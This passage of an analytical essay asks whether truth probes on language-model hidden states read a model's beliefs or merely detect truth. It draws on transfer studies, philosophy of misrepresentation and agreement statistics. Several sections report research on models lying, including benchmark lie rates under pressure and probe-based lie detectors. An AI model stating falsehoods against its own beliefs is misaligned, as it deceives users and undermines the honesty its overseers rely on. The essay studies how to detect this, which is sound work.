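For the last column, the researchers added the original scientific facts to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. These probes had seen the positive version of every fact in the test and hundreds of negated statements, but still did only slightly better than chance.

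About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe guessing at random would have scored about 50%. A score of 37% means that the probes often got the statements backwards, possibly because they had learned to detect whether words such as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

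One would expect this failure if probes relied on whatever cues fit the training labels. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that these particular probes were reading beliefs, unless the model itself mishandled the word "not". But it doesn't show that a better probe would fail too.

### How far truth probes transfer

Later studies have found better transfer, though with clear limits. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found two patterns in the hidden states, one that reverses when a statement is negated and one that tracks truth either way. Training a probe only on positive statements doesn't separate the two, so the probe may rely on the one that reverses.

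Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these patterns changes from layer to layer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with positive statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from the fourth layer onwards were almost perfect on new positive statements. But on negated ones, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

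The probe's success in the middle layers is strong evidence against the view that it does all the computation itself. A probe trained only on positive statements has no examples from which to learn how "not" changes a statement's truth. If it classifies negated statements correctly, the model must have taken the negation into account before the probe reads the hidden state.

The change across layers doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, though. They used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, and one would expect the model to have processed "not" long before those layers. Their model was also older, their probes were more complex, and they read the hidden state at the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences might have affected the result.

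Poulis and colleagues also found transfer between very different subjects. A probe trained on simple sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities. A more natural explanation is that the model computes a general signal of correctness for both kinds of statement, since this result would be a remarkable coincidence if the probe's weights depended on cues specific to arithmetic.

But probes transferred poorly to statements that required more steps. One task used statements about lists of cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these lists reached an AUC of 0.82, so the hidden states contained relevant information. A probe trained on lists of only two cities reached just 0.57 on the longer ones. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

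The prompt's wording also mattered. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best weights for simple facts changed almost completely in some layers. The model may store the same judgment in a different form when asked for it, or it may form a judgment only when asked. Either way, a probe trained under one prompt may not read the model's beliefs under another.

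Poulis and colleagues review other work with similarly mixed results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets helped. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that probes become less reliable when statements are worded less like the text the model was trained on. Overall, the evidence suggests that models compute something close to a general judgment of whether simple factual statements are true, and that probes rely more on features of the particular task as the statements get harder. So when a probe is much more accurate than the model's own answers on difficult questions, there is less reason to credit the model with the difference than the good transfer on simple questions might suggest.

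### Reading one model through another

Text-only classifiers are a weak test if they can only count words. Another language model would be a much stronger reader of the text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test whether a model's hidden states contain information about its performance that isn't available from outside the model.

Unlike the truth probes discussed so far, their probes predict whether the model's answer will be right, using the hidden state after the model has read the question but before it has written anything. Such a probe can succeed by detecting hard questions. That would not help a truth probe much, because it has to distinguish true statements from false ones about equally difficult subjects.

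The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states for the same questions. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers but doesn't answer questions.

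On the full test sets, other models' hidden states generally predicted a model's success as well as its own did. Gemma's own states had a small advantage on factual questions, but Llama's and Qwen's did not, and none of the three had one in mathematics. If Gemma's hidden states predict Llama's success just as well as Llama's do, a good prediction from Llama's states doesn't show that Llama has any special insight into what it knows.

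However, the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, and their results matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's states could therefore detect whether Gemma would answer correctly and use that to predict Llama's success. To remove this advantage, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

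On these questions, the model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving stored facts. In mathematics, the model's own states had no consistent advantage at any layer.

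The factual result suggests that hidden states contain something specific to the model, but the effect is small. When the researchers added a larger Qwen model as an outside observer, the gains in AUC for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the best outside ones. The lead reached 0.08 at the best single layer.

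Testing only on disagreements also disadvantages the outside probes. If Gemma's hidden state shows that Gemma knows the answer, that sign is now misleading, because the test includes only questions on which Llama did the opposite. The gap is still evidence that the models' states differ in a relevant way, but it probably overstates how much Llama's own states add.

Much of what these probes detect seems to be the model's familiarity with the subject. In a further test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran those through the model and trained probes on the result. On the factual questions, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On one of the mathematics sets, made up of word problems, they did no better than chance.

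The lesson for truth probes is indirect. Probes on another model's states would often judge statements correctly too, because that model has learned many of the same facts. We therefore can't tell from a probe's accuracy whose view it is reading, which is another reason to test probes on conflict cases.

### When the combination belongs to the model

Someone who thinks probes do read beliefs could reply that believers combine cues too. A woman wondering whether a shop is open looks at the lights, the sign on the door and the time, and forms her belief by weighing all three. We also credit people with beliefs they have never spelled out. Most of us believe that Napoleon never used a telephone, although few of us have ever considered it. The majority verdict isn't stored anywhere in the three-cue model, but that alone doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

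But the woman's weighing of the evidence guides what she does. If she changed her mind about the sign and the time, she might walk away. Reversing both of the cues that the three-cue model doesn't use would leave its answer the same, even where the majority had changed. The model is more like a detective who has three witness statements on file and trusts only one. A colleague who goes with the majority of the witnesses will be right more often, but she hasn't found out what the detective thinks.

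Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is reliably wrong about the stock market. You can make good forecasts by reversing everything he says, using only information from him. But your forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe's accuracy can't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

A probe's weights depend on the statements it is trained on, which offers another test. Suppose the researcher trains it on statements for which the third cue is right 90% of the time and the other two are still right 70% of the time. Logistic regression will give each cue a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often it is right. The third cue gets 2.20 and the others get 0.85 each. Those two add up to only 1.69, so the probe will always follow the third. It now attributes different beliefs to the same model. If the beliefs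 belonged to the model, they wouldn't depend on which statements the researcher chose to label. Agreement between probes trained on different subjects is therefore better evidence of belief than high accuracy on any one subject.

One can also train the probe on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. In the three-cue example, such a probe would put all its weight on the cue that the model follows, and its accuracy advantage over the model would vanish. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried something similar, training a probe to predict the multiple-choice answers of a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. On 155 of the model's wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's choice only 17.4%.

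Correct labels can't fully explain this result, because the probe wasn't trained on them. The result fits a model that usually favours the right option but sometimes fails to give it as its answer. But about 88% of the model's readable answers were correct, so they were close to correct labels. When the model answered the same question in different ways, the probe was also no better than chance at predicting which option the model would choose. The probe seems to have picked up something about the question rather than about the particular answer the model was about to give.

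The model and the probe may each do part of the computation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had a small Gemma model add three-digit numbers and selected a set of problems on which it was wrong half the time. Several kinds of probe could still read the first digit of the correct sum from the late layers with more than 90% accuracy. To find out whether the probes were doing the addition, the researchers looked at layer 5, where probes could read most digits of the two numbers almost perfectly. Probes could predict the sum accurately only in much deeper layers. Probes that could add the numbers themselves should have predicted it as soon as the numbers were readable.

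The model must therefore have done much of the calculation. But Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes learned to refine "partial, noisy information" about the sum than that the model had a clean representation of the right answer. If so, the model had computed most of what was needed to determine the right digit, but not the digit itself, and the probe's answers to those sums were better than any the model had reached.

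## The view that the probe detects truth rather than belief

Sun and colleagues' probes predicted the correct sums accurately but were unreliable evidence of what the model believed the sums to be. The same may be true of truth probes in general. High accuracy would then be evidence against the claim that a probe reads beliefs, though it had seemed to be evidence that the probe works.

### An argument from the model's mistakes

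If a model wrongly believes that bats are blind, a probe that reads its beliefs should return "true" for "Bats are blind". But the training set labels the sentence false, and logistic regression penalises the probe for departing from the labels. The penalty on each statement is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that reports the belief by giving "true" a probability of 95% leaves 5% for the correct label and incurs a penalty of 3.0, while one that gives "true" a probability of 5% incurs a penalty of only 0.05. Training therefore favours any weights that reverse the verdict on bats, as long as they don't add a larger penalty on other statements.

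Each time the probe stops reporting one of the model's false beliefs about statements in the training set, it becomes more accurate but worse at reading the model's beliefs. A perfectly accurate probe reports none of these false beliefs.

The argument works only if the training set includes some of the model's false beliefs. Gekhman and colleagues' training questions, for example, included almost none. So we can't conclude that a probe ignores beliefs just because its training labels were correct.

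*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpreting neural networks, describes a hypothetical network with a pattern of activity that stands for "horse" but also appears when the network mistakes a cow at night for a horse. A researcher who searched for the horse concept by looking for a pattern that appears if and only if a horse is present would miss it, because the network is sometimes wrong about horses. Someone who searches for a model's beliefs by looking for a perfect match with the truth could miss them for the same reason.

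### Why beliefs must be able to be wrong

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading guarantees that there is. On this definition, information can't be false, and Dretske remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

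Beliefs can be false, though. Dretske thought of them as internal representations, and concluded that they "must be capable of misrepresenting how things stand". He explained this capacity through learning. A child who learns from examples what a bird is develops an internal structure that responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has responded without that information. It still represents the aeroplane as a bird, because it developed to carry the information that a thing is a bird.

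This requirement became widely accepted. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, lists the possibility of misrepresentation as part of the "received view" of mental representation, although she rejects that view's account of how cognitive science works. In Dretske's later work, as Stich describes it, an internal state acquires the function of indicating something when it comes to cause a movement because it indicates that thing. A representation that helps to shape behaviour in this way is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

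On Dretske's account, if a probe is right about every statement, and not by coincidence, the hidden states carry information about truth in something like his strict sense. But a state can carry information that its owner doesn't believe. Dretske gives the example of glancing around a well-lit room that contains 28 people, all in plain view. Your visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but you didn't count them, so you don't believe that there are 28 and might guess 35. Someone who could inspect your experience in detail would get the number right every time, but would be wrong to conclude that you believed it. Likewise, a very accurate truth probe may be reading information that the model's hidden states carry but the model doesn't believe.

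Dretske also considers how we know which concept a child has learned. All the water she has seen contains oxygen atoms, so her training fits "contains oxygen" as well as it fits "water". To find out which she responds to, we can show her rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. Similarly, truth and belief go together on easy statements, so we can use conflict cases, where they differ, to find out which one a probe detects.

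It is harder to say what makes a language model wrong by its own standards. One speaker in the dialogue appeals to purpose. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because evolution selected hearts for that, and a model's concept of a horse could similarly fail to do what training shaped it to do. But developers first train language models to predict text, and people do write that bats are blind, so the same speaker worries that a model repeating a common falsehood may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

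A reader's reply to the dialogue suggests a better standard. The network is mistaken about the horse if its verdict leads it to expect the wrong things, such as brown fur when someone shines a torch on the animal. We can apply this standard without settling what a model's training was for. A model is mistaken about bats, for example, if it later answers that covering a bat's eyes makes no difference to what the bat can detect.

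### Harding's conditions for probes

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into tests that researchers can run on language models. She proposed that hidden states represent a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun, if they meet three conditions. First, the hidden states must carry information about the property, which a researcher can show by training a successful probe. Second, the model must use that information in its task. Third, it must be possible, at least in principle, for the hidden states to misrepresent the property.

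Harding includes misrepresentation because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. She imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would alter the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT then becomes more likely to label the sentence as grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

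This test can never find a misrepresentation if it includes a probe that is always right and always certain, however many mistakes the model makes. Harding requires the correction to move the prediction closer to the true label for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the rest of the model reads the hidden state. When only one label is right, Harding's measure of distance is −ln(q), the same quantity as the training penalty. If the probe gives "noun" a probability of 20%, the distance is 1.61, and a correction that raises the probability to 95% reduces it to 0.05. If the probe already gives "noun" 100%, the distance is zero and no correction can reduce it.

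One could conclude that the hidden states never misrepresent anything and that the model's mistakes arise later. That may be right for a model that has the correct verdict and then loses it. But the perfect probe could instead be reading the hidden state differently from the rest of the model, as the truth view would predict. Harding's proposal that plausible stand-ins should be linear and no larger than necessary doesn't decide between these explanations. A typical truth probe meets both conditions, but she leaves the full list of restrictions open.

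Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so the condition can't help diagnose whether a state is a representation. That may be a good reason to leave it out of a definition. It is less persuasive when we already suspect that a model has beliefs and want to know whether a particular probe reports them, because the probe's output when the model is mistaken is then some of the best evidence we have.

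### Accuracy on the right questions

Herrmann and Levinstein took an approach that Harding had applied to grammar and adapted it to belief. They set four requirements for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that the beliefs we decode from it are reasonably accurate on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent and don't change when we reword a statement. Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects. Use means that the representation helps determine the model's output.

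Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be generally accurate, even though beliefs can be false, mainly because we attribute beliefs to explain success. Language models do many things well, and if true beliefs are part of the explanation, then whatever we call the model's beliefs should be true fairly often. If a model represented truth badly and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling those representations beliefs.

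Herrmann and Levinstein also draw on the principle of charity, a rule for interpreting people whose language we don't know. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who helped develop it, argued that we have to start by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true, since otherwise we could make no sense of her. We start with beliefs about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, not beliefs about monetary policy or quantum computing. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise require accuracy only on settled questions where they are confident that the model has, or should have, true beliefs.

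The principle of charity doesn't make an interpretation better just because it gives the model more true beliefs. Davidson's assumption leaves room for many errors on difficult subjects. David Lewis's version of the principle counts more directly against a probe that is always right. In a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, Lewis says we should attribute to a person even "those errors which we think we would have made" with the same evidence and training. A language model has read millions of pages by people who make errors, so an interpreter who attributes none to it isn't following Lewis's advice.

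Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that Lewis's version is closer to a standard they reject, that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence. They grant that this standard might be more appealing in pure philosophy. By training a model on falsehoods, we could give it terrible beliefs that were still reasonable. But reasonableness is much harder to test than truth, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the high-quality text on the internet. Reasonable beliefs also explain success less well than true ones do.

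These are good reasons for a practical test, but testing for accuracy has a drawback. A probe that attributed no errors to a model with misleading evidence would get a perfect score for accuracy, even though it would do badly on a test of reasonableness. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness may matter more when researchers train a model on specially chosen data. In that case, the researchers would also know which errors to look for.

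### Whether a perfect probe would pass

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that they don't need Harding's misrepresentation condition. They argue that a model with a representation of truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. Part of testing whether the model uses the representation is switching these values and seeing what happens.

This is correct about the model's representation, but the probe is separate and can be free of error even where the representation isn't. Suppose a probe gets every statement right while the model is wrong about many of them. The probe meets the accuracy requirement, which sets only a minimum. It is also perfectly coherent, because truths never contradict one another and don't depend on wording, and perfectly uniform, because it is right about cities and numbers alike.

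A probe that faithfully reads a model's beliefs could easily score worse on accuracy, coherence and uniformity than one that detects truth. If the model accepts a claim in one wording and rejects it in another, or accepts two incompatible cures for the same disease, the faithful probe has to report the inconsistency. A researcher who chose between the two probes by those criteria would then choose the one that misreads the model.

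Use is therefore the only one of the four requirements that the perfect probe could fail, and researchers don't always test for it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether truth directions are consistent across logical transformations and whether they generalise. It concludes that truthfulness probes could help elicit models' latent knowledge, but it doesn't address whether models use the directions to make predictions.

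Herrmann and Levinstein present true beliefs as a practical starting point, hoping that researchers who can reliably identify true beliefs can then extend the method to systematically false ones. But a truth detector and a belief reader do equally well on true beliefs, and if a researcher has picked the truth detector, it will fail when extended to false ones. So a misrepresentation condition may be redundant in an account of what beliefs are, but it is a useful check on a probe. When we have independent reason to think that a model believes something false, the probe should classify it as believed.

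### What a probe has to go on

The claim that a probe "detects truth" is problematic because the probe's only input is a list of numbers. It can't check a statement about bats, for example, by examining a bat.

A model could read exactly the same text in two worlds, even if bats were blind in only one of them. Its weights would be the same in both, so "Bats are blind" would produce the same hidden state, and any given probe would give the same output, which would be wrong in one of the worlds. If researchers in each world trained their own probe on correct labels, the two probes might disagree, but only because the labels differed. A probe can therefore be right only because of what the model learned from its text, what the probe learned from its labels, or luck.

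Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars as one that a model couldn't reasonably be sure about. Something that detected truth directly would classify it correctly, but a probe would have to guess, and more training on facts about cities wouldn't help.

"Truth detection" therefore describes what the labels track, but doesn't explain how the probe matches them. If a probe correctly classifies "Bats aren't blind" as true, it may be reading knowledge that the model's own answers don't reveal, or it may be computing the answer itself. The argument from mistakes still rules out a perfect match between the probe and a fallible model's beliefs, but it doesn't identify what the probe has matched instead.

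The model might compute a signal that closely follows the truth but isn't its belief. Language models have to predict what many kinds of people write, so they would benefit from keeping track of what scientists accept or what most people think. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that several such properties, including acceptance by the scientific community, coincide with truth on any practical test set. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that probes might identify properties that correlate with truth in the training data, such as being commonly believed.

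An atheist who has studied theology can sort sentences by whether the Church accepts them. A brain scan that detected this sorting would be reading something that was really in her head, but it would be wrong about her beliefs. A probe that read a model's representation of scientific opinion would likewise be detecting something in the model other than its beliefs. The probe would need little computation of its own, and it would be very accurate on most factual questions.

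There is some evidence that models keep signals of this kind separate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to "era-believed" statements, which are falsehoods that people once found plausible. The researchers concede that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. But when they trained another probe to separate era-believed statements from "era-false" ones, its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's. This suggests that the truth probe reads something largely distinct from whatever marks a falsehood as one that people of the period would endorse. The angle doesn't show whether either direction represents the model's own belief, because that depends on which one guides what the model says when it isn't role-playing.

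### Easy questions and missed ones

A probe's overall accuracy combines its accuracy on questions the model answers correctly with its accuracy on questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions, which the model answers correctly, and 10 hard ones, which it gets wrong. A probe that always agrees with the model's answers scores 90%, while one that is always right scores 100%.

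Both probes meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement by succeeding on the 90 easy questions, which any competent believer would get right. The truth of their verdicts is no objection to either probe. Probe B scores higher only because of the ten questions on which it contradicts the model's answers. If the model answered those ten sincerely but was mistaken, probe A reads its beliefs better, despite its lower score.

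Researchers who study lying have good reason to exclude sincere mistakes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary helpful persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions that the model answered incorrectly. They then had the model play a character who denies the facts, and tested whether probes could still recover the default belief.

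This separates what the model believes from what it says, as a test of lie detectors must. But on every question that remains, the default belief is true, so a probe that tracked the facts regardless of the model's beliefs would score as well as one that read the beliefs perfectly. Harding recommends looking for misrepresentation in the cases where the system fails. For a truth probe, these include the questions that the lie-detection researchers discarded, where the model gives the same wrong answer five times out of five and has no reason to lie.

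## How accurate a reader of beliefs should be

When a model sincerely gives the same wrong answer every time, a probe that reads its beliefs should be wrong too. Over a whole test, a perfect belief reader is right exactly as often as the model's beliefs are. If p is the probe's accuracy and b is the share of questions on which the model's belief is true, then:

p = b

A probe that reads a model's beliefs should score b, the accuracy of those beliefs, regardless of a, the accuracy of the model's answers. A probe that scores lower must misread some true beliefs, and one that scores higher must give the correct answer in some cases where the model's belief is false. If b is higher than a, a probe that reads beliefs will be more accurate than the answers, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe isn't reading beliefs.

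But b is normally below 1. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimated b without a probe by asking models neutral questions several times and treating consistent replies as beliefs. Highly capable models tended to be right more than 70% of the time. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs, so newer models would probably do better on the same questions.

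### How answers can fall short of beliefs

Suppose that a model gives one option a probability of 70% on every yes-or-no question in a test, and that this option is right 70% of the time. The model is then calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If we treat the option it favours as its belief, b is 70%. A program that always picks the likelier option will also be right 70% of the time. But a program that samples will pick the favoured option on only 70% of the questions, and its accuracy will be:

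0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

A perfect belief reader would be 12 points more accurate than these answers, although the model is concealing nothing. The answers differ from the model's beliefs on 30% of the questions because the program draws each answer at random.

Calibration is a realistic assumption for some models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and compared the most common answer's share with how often that answer was right. The two generally matched for models, even small ones, that had only learned to predict text and answered directly.

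A probe's accuracy advantage over the model's answers therefore depends on how a researcher generates those answers. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, beat sampling on most of the benchmarks it covers. For questions about images, *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that sampling can't do better than greedy decoding if the model is well calibrated and much more confident in its top answer than in the others. Anyone who compares a probe with sampled answers should also compare it with greedy ones.

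Sampling can explain only a limited gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers. If a calibrated model's beliefs are right with frequency b, its sampled answers to yes-or-no questions are right at least b² + (1 − b)² of the time. Their accuracy is this low only when the model is equally confident about every question. If the sampled answers are 70% accurate, b can therefore be at most about 82%. Sampling by a calibrated model could explain why a probe scores 75%, but not why it scores 95%.

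Models that reason before answering can have a larger gap. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, on grade-school maths problems, the most common answer from models without further training was almost always right, although many individual attempts were wrong. The models probably didn't already believe that answer when they read the question. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard maths problem until it has finished reasoning. A probe applied before the reasoning starts may therefore have no belief to read.

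### What a surplus implies about the model

To treat a probe's accuracy as the accuracy of the model's beliefs, we have to accept that the model contradicts its beliefs at a certain rate. Call this the departure rate, e. On yes-or-no questions, a departure can happen in two ways. Let x be the share of questions on which the model believes the right answer but gives the wrong one, and y the share on which it believes the wrong answer but gives the right one. Then:

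b − a = x − y

e = x + y = (b − a) + 2y

Since y can't be negative, the departure rate is at least b − a. To get a single figure, we need an assumption about y. The simplest is that the model is equally likely to depart from a true belief and a false one. In that case x = eb and y = e(1 − b), which gives:

e = (b − a) / (2b − 1)

For a model whose answers are right 70% of the time, the results are:

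| Probe accuracy, taken as b | Lowest possible e | e if departures are independent of truth | Highest possible e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 10% | 55% |
| 95% | 25% | 28% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The highest figures describe a model that happens to answer correctly wherever its belief is false.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. If a calibrated model is 95% confident on half the questions and 55% confident on the other half, its beliefs are right 75% of the time and its sampled answers 70.5% of the time. The formula gives a departure rate of 9%, but the real rate is 25%. Most of the departures happen on the uncertain questions, where the model's beliefs are often false, so many departures produce correct answers and offset the ones that produce errors. A model that hides what it knows would depart mostly where its beliefs are true, so its rate would be close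 to the minimum. The assumption matters much less for a probe that scores 95% or more, because the range of possible departure rates is narrow.

### Checking the departure rate without a probe

These formulas are useful because researchers can try to estimate e independently. Suppose they find that a model with 70% answer accuracy departs from its beliefs on 5% of questions. Its beliefs can then be right at most 75% of the time, since b can't exceed a + e. If departures are independent of truth, b = (a − e) / (1 − 2e), or about 72%. A probe that scores 95% on those questions must misreport the model's beliefs on at least 20% of them:

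share of beliefs misreported ≥ p − a − e

Ren and colleagues' benchmark offers one way to estimate e. They wrote prompts that gave models a reason to state a falsehood, then asked neutrally about the same facts three times. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If a model's neutral replies conflicted, they recorded it as having no belief on that fact. They counted a lie only when the model's statement under pressure contradicted a consistent belief.

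Ten prominent models from 2024 and 2025 lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Llama 3.1 405B lied 28% of the time. If a probe with 95% accuracy is reading a model's beliefs, then the model contradicts its own beliefs on ordinary questions about as often as Llama did under pressure to lie. This is possible, but it would need an explanation.

The benchmark can't settle whether a probe more accurate than a model's own answers can be reading its beliefs, because it defines a model's beliefs as what the model consistently says under neutral conditions. If a model has a belief that it never expresses under those conditions, as supporters of hidden knowledge suggest, the benchmark will miss it.

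Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for answers that departed from a model's beliefs on ordinary prompts. They gave 16 models lists of invented people and who could contact whom, with one link missing from the chain. They asked whether the person at one end of the chain could reach the person at the other, then asked the same about a shorter stretch with the same missing link. They took the answer to the second, easier question as the model's belief, and counted how often the model got it right after getting the first wrong. For most models this happened more often as the lists grew. It began at about 20 people for the stronger models and at five for phi-4, a weaker one.

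This is at best a rough estimate of x. A model that guessed at random on both questions would fail the first and pass the second 25% of the time. A model might also overlook the gap in a long list and notice it only when asked the shorter question, in which case it has changed its mind rather than contradicted a belief. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the count alone can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability. They combine it with a measure of whether the model leans consistently towards one answer, but a model that tends to assume long chains are complete could show such a lean without deception.

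Another check is to ask a model to judge its own output. If a model's wrong answers contradict true beliefs it holds, it should reject many of them on review. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had produced one example of a concept and 0.60 when they had listed several. So models sometimes disagree with their own output, and how often they do depends heavily on the task.

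However, a self-consistent model can still be wrong. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, possibly because these models had stable false beliefs about medicine. If so, a good belief reader would make the same mistakes.

### Why accuracy can't identify a belief reader

Even if we knew exactly how accurate the model's beliefs are, a probe with the same accuracy might not be reading them. Suppose the beliefs and the probe's verdicts are each right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on all 100 if they are wrong on the same 25, but on only 50 if they have no errors in common.

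Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the general limits. Applied to a probe and a model's beliefs, they are:

lowest possible agreement = |p + b − 1|

highest possible agreement = 1 − |p − b|

Geirhos and colleagues used this kind of analysis to compare people with image-recognition networks, and found that the two made mistakes on the same pictures only slightly more often than chance would predict. Two systems can therefore be similarly accurate but reach their answers in very different ways.

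For a perfectly accurate probe, both limits equal b. If 95% of the model's beliefs are true, the probe agrees with 95% of them. This agreement doesn't show that the probe reads beliefs, because someone with an answer key would match the model's beliefs just as often without looking at its hidden states.

A correction for chance makes this clear. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is:

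κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ is always 0 when exactly one of the two systems is perfect. In the example above, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 95%, so κ is 0.

When the two accuracies are equal, κ can be read as the share of questions on which the probe copies the model's belief, if its output is independent of that belief on the rest. For example, two systems that are each right 75% of the time will agree on 62.5% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.47, which is what we would see if the probe copied the model's belief on 47% of the questions.

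Klein and colleagues also recommend testing against a reference system that is right and wrong equally often. For a belief probe, this means choosing questions on which half of the model's beliefs are false. A perfect belief reader would then agree with the model on every question and be right on half of them, while a perfect truth detector would agree with the model on only half. Such a test needs many questions because κ is noisy. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

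### Questions the model has no evidence about

Some questions limit how accurate any probe can be, whatever it reads. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the example of a coin. Someone who has flipped a coin only a few times may not know whether it is fair, and more flips would help them find out. But even someone who knows for certain that it is fair can't predict the next flip.

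Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin 1,000 times and writes a statement about each flip, such as "Flip 317 landed heads", with equal numbers of true and false statements. The model's training data contains no information about the results, and labels for other flips don't help either, so a probe should be right about half the time. Its score would usually fall between 47% and 53% by chance. If it reliably scored 60%, then probably either the labels had leaked into the statements or the test had some other flaw.

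Events after the end of a model's training can serve the same purpose, but only if nothing in its training data helps predict them. A model can reasonably do better than chance on future court rulings, because it has read the precedents. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, a 2026 study of forecasting tests, contrasts such rulings with share prices during the Covid pandemic. It points out that no forecaster in December 2019 could have anticipated the events behind those prices, so a model that ranks the shares well is probably using later information.

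Leaks can inflate scores considerably. When the same study tested estimates of basketball players' salaries, the most accurate method scored 0.889, while one designed to exclude information from after the cut-off date scored 0.695. The study attributes most of the first method's apparent skill to contracts signed after that date.

Flaws in probe tests can be harder to spot. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. They also found that rough rules for marking answers correct could create an apparent signal that persisted in tests on new tasks.

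They designed another test to rule out such clues. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and a statement gives its final position, correctly or incorrectly. The false positions are the correct ones for other paths, so the position alone doesn't show whether the statement is true, and a classifier given only the position scored 0.500. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the probe scored only 0.58, and the model's own margin scored 0.54.

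Unlike the result of a coin flip, the ant's position follows from the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could in principle recover the moves from the hidden states and calculate where the ant ends up. This probe's near failure suggests that it depended on the model to do the calculation, which counts against the view that probes can generally do such calculations themselves.

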